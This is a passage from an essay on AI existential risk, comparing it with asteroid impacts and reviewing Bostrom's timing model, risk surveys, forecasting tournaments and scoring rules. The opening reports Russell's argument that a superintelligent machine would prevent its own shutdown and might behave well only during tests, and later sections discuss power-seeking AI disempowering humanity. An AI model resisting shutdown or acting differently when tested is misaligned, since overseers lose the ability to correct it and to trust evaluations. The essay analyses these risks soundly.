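An asteroid also doesn't react when someone prepares a rocket. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee an attempt to switch it off and take steps to prevent it, because it would fail at its objective if it stopped running. He compares the idea of simply switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". If he is right, such a machine might also behave well during a test in order to pass it, which would make testing even less informative than in Bostrom's model.

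This difference makes AI the harder problem, but only once systems are capable enough to outwit the people in charge of them. Until then, people can switch them off. People can also change the design of an AI system, which they can't do with an asteroid. Russell himself proposes that people stop giving machines fixed objectives.

An AI catastrophe, unlike an asteroid impact, might leave intelligent life on Earth. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that Bostrom's original case for putting extinction first concerned the permanent loss of all such life, an assumption the essay finds most natural for a massive asteroid. An AI that replaced humanity might survive and build its own civilisation. Tegmark thinks it would probably lack anything like human consciousness, compassion or morality, in which case its survival would be little comfort. Nobody knows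 whether he is right. The answer matters a great deal to someone whose case depends on the distant future, but it makes no difference to the 8.2 billion people who would die either way.

### Bostrom's surgery

AI might bring enormous benefits, whereas leaving an asteroid alone brings none. Tegmark answers that some characters in the film oppose deflecting the object because it is valuable. He agrees that superintelligence could end disease and poverty if its goals matched ours. Russell adds that a disaster would prevent us from getting these benefits. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the accident.

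Those answers work well against people who mention the benefits to avoid discussing the risk, but less well against Bostrom, who includes both in one calculation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

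In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The case for accepting a small risk from AI doesn't depend on gaining as much as 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would still be 33%. An extra 15 days of life expectancy would be enough to justify a risk of one in a thousand. For someone who counts only people now alive, this possible gain is the difference between AI and an asteroid that most weakens the comparison.

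Superintelligence could also be developed later, and a delay might make AI safer. The table shows the best times to wait, taken from the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They come from a version of the model in which life after superintelligence is twice as good as before, the future is discounted at 3% a year, and each extra year of life adds less value than the last.

| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
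|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | never build |
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | no wait | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | no wait | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Astronomers issue a worldwide warning when an asteroid has a 1% chance of impact, but in every row of this table, the best choice at a 1% chance of AI catastrophe is to go ahead immediately.

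If superintelligence would have prevented all 170,000 deaths a day, delaying it by 48 days would lose roughly 8.2 million lives. Removing a one-in-a-thousand extinction risk saves as many in expectation, counting only people alive today. If Kosonen's 12 trillion future lives also count, removing that risk saves 12 billion lives in expectation, as many as a delay of nearly 200 years would lose at today's death rate.

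Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of delay, even to people now alive. It sets everyone's chance of dying at one in 40 each year, which produces the right life expectancy but implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, compared with about 62 million in reality. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then without discounting, waiting is better until the risk has fallen to about 20% at Bostrom's death rate, or about 7% at the real one.

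### The replies to Bostrom

Yudkowsky responded furiously, telling people who want immortality to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, instead of "taking a 96% chance of killing the planet". He called it selfish and evil to gamble with the lives of other people's children. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the response in *AI #156 Part 2*.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper strengthens that complaint by letting the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model would then also justify killing 96% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each, which few people would compare to surgery.

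The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a surgical patient's own preferences count, while in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides by adding up years of life. Many people want their children to do well, or want the world not to end, and would give up some chance of a longer life for that. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He also said that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, or as his own view all things considered, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

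Oliver Habryka, another critic, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on extremely slim chances of immortality. This is an overstatement, because the simple model rejects any gamble for 1,400 years of life with less than about a one-in-35 chance of success. But a generation that followed the model and saw a one-in-20 chance would have taken it, and we would probably not exist.

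Mowshowitz reports that when people had to name the highest risk they would accept, a majority chose less than 1%. That is far below 97%, though it doesn't show how many would accept a risk of one in a thousand. Bostrom's critics have a strong case against his highest figures but a weaker one against the claim that benefits to living people can outweigh a very small risk. The asteroid comparison does not strengthen their case against that claim.

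### Kent's asteroid test

Asteroids have also been used to judge how much man-made risk to accept. During the dispute over the Brookhaven collider, several people involved in policy there and at CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent uses the usual estimate of one 10 km asteroid impact per 100 million years, allows for the chance that some people would survive, and gets a limit of about one in a billion per year. A stricter version requires the man-made risk to be far below that.

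Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he rejects it because one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that its victims were a small fraction of all those who died. The asteroid risk is also not inevitable, since people can find asteroids and may be able to deflect them.

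That last objection has become stronger since Kent made it in 2003. Kosonen's figure for the remaining risk from asteroids over 10 km wide, one in 15 billion this century, is about 1,500 times lower than the limit in the test. If the limit followed the remaining risk, physicists would have to make their colliders 1,500 times safer just because telescopes had improved.

Kent prefers to look at expected deaths. The CERN team's limit on the risk from the Brookhaven collider, 1 in 500 million per year, comes close to passing the asteroid test. But over the collider's planned ten-year run, with six billion people then alive, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

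He derives a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million per year. A typical accident would kill about five people. Applying the same standard to a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to one in 10²².

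A one-in-a-thousand risk per century from AI is 10,000 times the limit in the asteroid test and ten billion times Kent's stricter one. But Kent admits his limit may be too strict because it leaves out benefits. He insists only that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. Leaving out benefits matters much more for AI than for a collider, if Bostrom is even roughly right about what AI could do for people's health. Kent's point about consent still applies, because most of the people an AI company puts at risk have never agreed to that risk.

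### When the defence is dangerous

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned of this "deflection dilemma" in the 1990s. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces the idea back to the Cold War, when people sometimes called it "Ivan's Hammer". ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.)

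Simple geometry gives some support to the worry that a system for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them at Earth. Suppose a system can shift an asteroid's path by one Earth radius, just enough to turn a direct hit into a near miss. It can also redirect an asteroid that would have passed within one Earth radius of the surface so that it hits. If we ignore Earth's gravity, such misses are three times as common as hits. A system that could shift paths ten times as far could turn 120 asteroids into weapons for every one that was already going to hit Earth.

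On the other hand, an asteroid makes a poor weapon. An attacker might have to wait years for it to arrive, while other countries could see it through telescopes and try to deflect it. A state that can reach an asteroid probably has faster ways to destroy a city. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* also argues that the future of military technology is too uncertain for anyone to set priorities by picking out particular weapons in advance.

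Precautions against AI can backfire too, and Bostrom lists ways a pause might do so. If governments exempted national security, AI work could move into military programmes with less public oversight. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could bring a sudden and dangerous leap. And if the pause came too early, people might refuse another one when they needed it.

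Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he notes that a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research. His list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Astronomers' version of the problem is easier because searching the sky gives nobody a weapon, and for most asteroids they can wait to build a deflection system until they find one that needs deflecting.

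## What probabilities have been given for AI catastrophe, and how good is the forecasters' record?

Most published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century lie between one in a thousand and one in four. These estimates are degrees of belief, so they depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how researchers word the question.

### Ord's table and Carlsmith's chain

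The best-known figures are in a table in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives the chance of existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years.

| Source | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
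| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want, at one in ten. That is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and about 60% of his total of one in six for all risks. The asteroid estimate comes from the record of past impacts. For AI, Ord starts from a roughly even chance that machines will outperform people at almost everything within the century, so his one in ten implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do.

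In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

1. People become able to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and have advanced abilities, at a cost they can afford (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
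3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. The systems end up permanently disempowering all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

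Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith can say which step they reject. But the product is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the steps. If every step is ten percentage points less likely, the product falls to 1.6%. If every step is ten points more likely (with the last one capped at 100%), it rises to 12.7%. Few people could say whether their credence in step 3 is 30%, 40% or 50%.

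### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers about the long-term effects of their work. In 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%.

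The larger 2023 round, led by Katja Grace, got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and produced the same two medians. A version of the question that asked about the next hundred years also had a median of 5%. Its mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers.

The 5% estimate for extinction from AI by any route and the 10% estimate for extinction through loss of control can't both be right, because the first includes the second. The questions went to different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a particular route to disaster apparently doubled the typical answer.

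Only about 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey answered it, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, the mean across all recipients would fall from 14.4% to about 2.2%, and the median would be zero. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the low response rate could matter a great deal.

### The 2022 tournament

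The most careful early attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

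The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. They had money at stake, but nobody could be paid after human extinction for having predicted it correctly. On the long-range questions the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that careful people who seek the truth independently should reach similar answers, so the best way to predict others' answers is to seek the truth oneself.

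They did not end up close together. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. (The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.)

Answers varied widely around the median in each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12% and another quarter at most 0.25%. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, while a quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

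Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the participants' disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

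Even 0.12% is slightly more than one in a thousand, so the typical sceptic in that study could accept the premise of the popular argument. They would disagree with the concerned group mainly about how much action that premise justifies.

Not all skilled forecasters give low probabilities. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in online forecasting contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. This isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a takeover might leave people alive, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

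### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel the institute now runs, with monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, which is consistent with his view that forecasts about AI are useful as long as they concern events people can later check.

Most of the panel's questions are of that kind, but in May and June 2026 the institute also asked about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave one answer assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, which produces AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical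 tasks.

| Median expert: AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A disaster on this scale is a global catastrophe, but most would leave survivors who could rebuild. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought an AI catastrophe of this size was four times as likely as extinction by AI, and superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. If similar ratios hold for the new panel, its figures for 2100 correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 0.4% with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. This crude conversion suggests that the typical panel expert's estimate is not far from the tournament's range.

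The same survey also covered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters as a group don't dismiss the dangers of AI. In written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster could grow to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier accidents to force governments to act first.

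Personal estimates from prominent people tend to be higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (9 September 2026) reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

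The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, prompted the report. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current systems low, so his estimate is about systems that companies haven't built yet.

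The main estimates refer to different events and periods.

| Who | Year | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the follow-up study | 2024 | existential catastrophe from AI | by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | extinction from AI | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | extinction from AI | by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, survey median | 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | next 100 years | 5% |
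| Carlsmith | 2021 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Ord | 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | next 100 years | 10% |
| Expert panel, slow or rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | by 2100 | 2% or 10% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans | next 10 years | over 10% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up study | 2024 | existential catastrophe from AI | by 2100 | 20% |
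| Samotsvety | 2022 | takeover by misaligned AI | by 2100 | 25% |

Differences in the period are easy to miss. Hubinger's figure looks like Ord's, but he expects as much danger in ten years as Ord did in a hundred. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it comes to about 0.05% per decade, and Hubinger's estimate is more than 200 times as high. (Few forecasters would spread the risk evenly, so this overstates or understates the gap depending on when they expect the danger.)

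### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also tested how much the form of a question affects the public's answers. People asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Others, who were asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and given examples of very unlikely events, gave a median answer of 1 in 15 million.

The second figure, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times lower than the first, 5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, 5% amounts to 410 million expected deaths, and 1 in 15 million amounts to about 550. A percentage scale encourages people to answer with whole numbers between 1 and 100, while examples such as lightning strikes draw their attention to much smaller probabilities. Answers wouldn't differ this much if people had settled opinions, so public polls on this question seem to measure little besides the effect of how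 it is asked.

The way a question is asked also influences experts, though less than it does other people. The 2023 survey asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave this an even chance by 2047. Other researchers were asked a similar question about every *occupation*, and they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI over a fixed period will get very different results depending on which date they use.

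Even professional forecasters can misinterpret a forecast. The institute first reported that its panel gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and the average answer was 23%. Someone could give that answer because they were certain that exactly 23 of every 100 panellists would choose the rapid scenario, which would leave no chance that most of the panel would. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* brought out the difference in late 2025, and the institute corrected its report.

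Forecasts also depend on how the question defines its terms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave it a 96% chance. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

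People interpret these probabilities differently. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people take it as they would a warning about an aircraft. Most people are right to do so, because a 10% credence should have the same weight in a decision wherever it comes from. Researchers who only mean that they have no idea should say that instead of giving a number.

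### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The Stern Review weighted people's welfare equally whenever they live, and discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year only because future people might never exist. That figure was an assumption, but it can come to be treated as a forecast.

After *t* years the weight is *e*^(−0.001*t*), which is about 0.905 after a century. The remaining 9.5% is the extinction risk that Fortune reported. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used the Stern figure in a 2016 report on catastrophic risks, and journalists presented the 9.5% almost as a finding.

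The economists had chosen a discount rate that seemed reasonable to them. Many others use higher rates. At 1% a year, the weight after a century is 0.37, which by the same reading would mean a 63% chance of human extinction within the century. Nobody would have believed that figure, but it would have been as well supported as the 9.5%.

A risk of 0.1% a year from 2022 to 2100 comes to 7.5%, close to the tournament experts' 6% for extinction from any cause. The match is a coincidence, but someone collecting estimates from the literature might think that one confirmed the other.

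### How well people forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who discovered the first superforecasters and helped organise the tournament, has spent decades scoring predictions. His early work found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Superforecasters do much better, but mostly on questions that close within a year or so.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a rare test of longer forecasts. They scored forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster where specialists had no advantage to begin with. So experts can know something about the world 25 years ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that, unlike AI,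 change slowly, and on such subjects someone who predicts that most things will stay the same is usually right.

The tournament's short-term questions are starting to show how accurate its forecasters were. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four were about AI. Three of these covered language models' performance on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did better on all four than most participants had expected.

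| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models drove all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts made it only two to four times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If the results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the combined outcome about 65 times as likely, which would be strong evidence for their view of AI progress. Both groups erred in the same direction, and even the experts gave what happened an average probability of only 25%.

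Across all 38 questions the experts had no such advantage, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. This was partly because forecasters did badly on other subjects. For example, they were too optimistic about green technology and overestimated how fast the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

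The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a much larger study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied. However, the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions that matter most.

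### What short-term skill shows

The forecasters' accuracy so far does little to show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks, and the best forecasters included both worried and unworried people.

AI systems have recently become nearly as good as the best human forecasters on short questions. Metaculus regularly runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points per question for the professionals, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, although humans still took the top four individual places.

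In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found much the same on a separate test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, hasn't found that AI models match them in its client work, though it admits its sample is small. It also cites the professionals' wide leads on Metaculus, which have since almost disappeared. It argues more convincingly that contests on short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

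That applies to people as much as to bots. A good record on questions that close within months shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence, revise an opinion and distinguish 60% from 80%. These skills help in predicting what AI will be able to do next year, which is relevant to the long-term danger. But the record contains no extinctions and hardly any forecasts that took decades to resolve, so it gives little reason to prefer one forecaster's 1% to another's one in a million. The usual scoring methods make this problem worse.

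### Why scores miss small probabilities

A scoring rule grades probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and all other scores are negative. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better.

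Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first person loses about 0.01 points under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score, while the second loses practically nothing. On an everyday question, saying 80% instead of 70% about something that happens gains 0.13 points under the logarithmic score and 0.05 under the Brier score. That one improvement therefore offsets the loss from exaggerating 13 remote dangers under the logarithmic score, or 500 under the Brier score.

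Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability *p* of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports a probability below a floor ε of 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two differ on only one question in a hundred. They ask how many forecasts it takes to see that F is better.

Under the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage on an event with *p* below ε is

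*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≈ *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this is ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. Under the Brier score, the expected advantage is (ε − *p*)², which averages ε³/3, or about 0.00000033.

Luck causes much larger differences. The variance of a forecaster's score on a single question is about 0.1, so the variance of the average over *N* questions is 0.1/*N*. To detect F's advantage, the standard deviation √(0.1/*N*) must be no larger than the advantage itself, which means

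*N* ≥ 0.1 / (advantage)²

That gives about 160 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and 900 billion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor round these to a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that systematic overestimation of tiny risks is "empirically undetectable".

This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck cancels out on the 99% of questions where they agree. About 100,000 shared questions are then enough to give F a roughly 95% chance of scoring better than G under either rule. About 1,000 of those questions concern events with a true chance below 1%. G gives each of these events a 1% chance and so expects ten to happen, but only about five do.

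A test could use far fewer questions if it asked only about remote dangers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster's figures were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. Detecting the same error in someone who habitually says one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such questions. Forecasting platforms have already resolved about a million questions, so a test on this scale is feasible for rare events in general.

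A good record on other risks still wouldn't settle much about AI. A forecaster may be careful about earthquakes and bank failures but exaggerate the one danger that frightens them, or dismiss the one that sounds like science fiction. To correct for that, researchers would need many past events similar to an AI catastrophe, and it's unclear whether any are similar enough.

### Are the estimates too high or too low?

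Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, they write, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Some forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good and takes existential risk very seriously.

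The tournament gives some idea of how much this selection could matter. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. If the same share of the AI experts had attended one, and those attendees gave all the highest answers, the median of the remaining AI experts would be at the 29th percentile of the whole group, a little above the quarter who said 0.25% or less. In the worst case, selection could explain the entire gap between experts and superforecasters. But correcting for it would probably not bring the AI experts' median below 0.25%, unless the remaining experts were biased too.

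They also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an uncertain forecaster reason to report the high end of their range, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero to an event that happens. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the best strategy is to report the average. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should report 0.505%. That is close to the top of the range, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

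They also worry that the published medians will anchor later forecasts, especially under reciprocal scoring, since the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to look up their previous ones. Anchoring would make forecasters agree more than the evidence warrants, and it would preserve an estimate that was too low as easily as one that was too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons why forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to restrict AI. That may be a sound principle for governments, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. They also predict that restricting AI would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the same unmeasured probability.

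The best reason to suspect that the forecasters' estimates are too low is their record on AI progress. In the 2026 survey, experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If a superforecaster who reached 0.38% by assuming slow progress now assumed rapid progress and applied the same factor, the estimate would rise to about 1.9%. That would close most of the gap with the tournament's AI experts, but it would still be far below Hubinger's figure. Superforecasters who already expected rapid progress in 2022, or who think catastrophe unlikely however capable AI becomes, would need a smaller correction.

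The wording of the questions can also make the risk look smaller. The tournament asked about extinction, which excludes existential catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Carlsmith's method covers only the route he describes. Long chains of steps can also lower estimates, because people hesitate to give any single step more than 90%, and six steps at 90% multiply to 53%.

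Financial motives are harder to interpret because they could bias employees in either direction. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios notes that many people took it as either a blunder or fear marketing. But employees with shares in an AI company also have a reason to play down its dangers. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior staff know more about the systems, or because the companies promote people who share their founders' fears.

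The evidence about bias is therefore mixed. Selection is a good reason to discount the highest estimates, particularly those from people who chose their careers because of the danger. But the only errors anyone has scored are the underestimates of AI progress, and these give the superforecasters more reason than the experts to revise their views.

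## Can an event without precedent be given a reliable probability?

If a forecaster's record can't show that an estimate is right, the estimate needs other support. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, by deducing the number from a theory, or by asking for trust in their personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to the public.

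### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. This set of past cases is called the reference class. It could reasonably consist of drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

The choice of comparison matters more in politics. Tetlock gives the example of Greece, which seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015. A forecaster could have compared its possible exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose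 control of it.

Plentiful data may not make the probability reliable either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls follow a power law. Extrapolating that power law to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The power law fits death tolls across three powers of ten and would have to hold for another seven. Its exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the study period, and across seven powers of ten that difference changes the probability by a factor of about 30 billion.

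Rare events may also be missing from the record. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives the example of a disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening each year, which has a 67% chance of not appearing in a century of records. Counting near misses helps, but deciding what qualifies as one reintroduces personal judgement.

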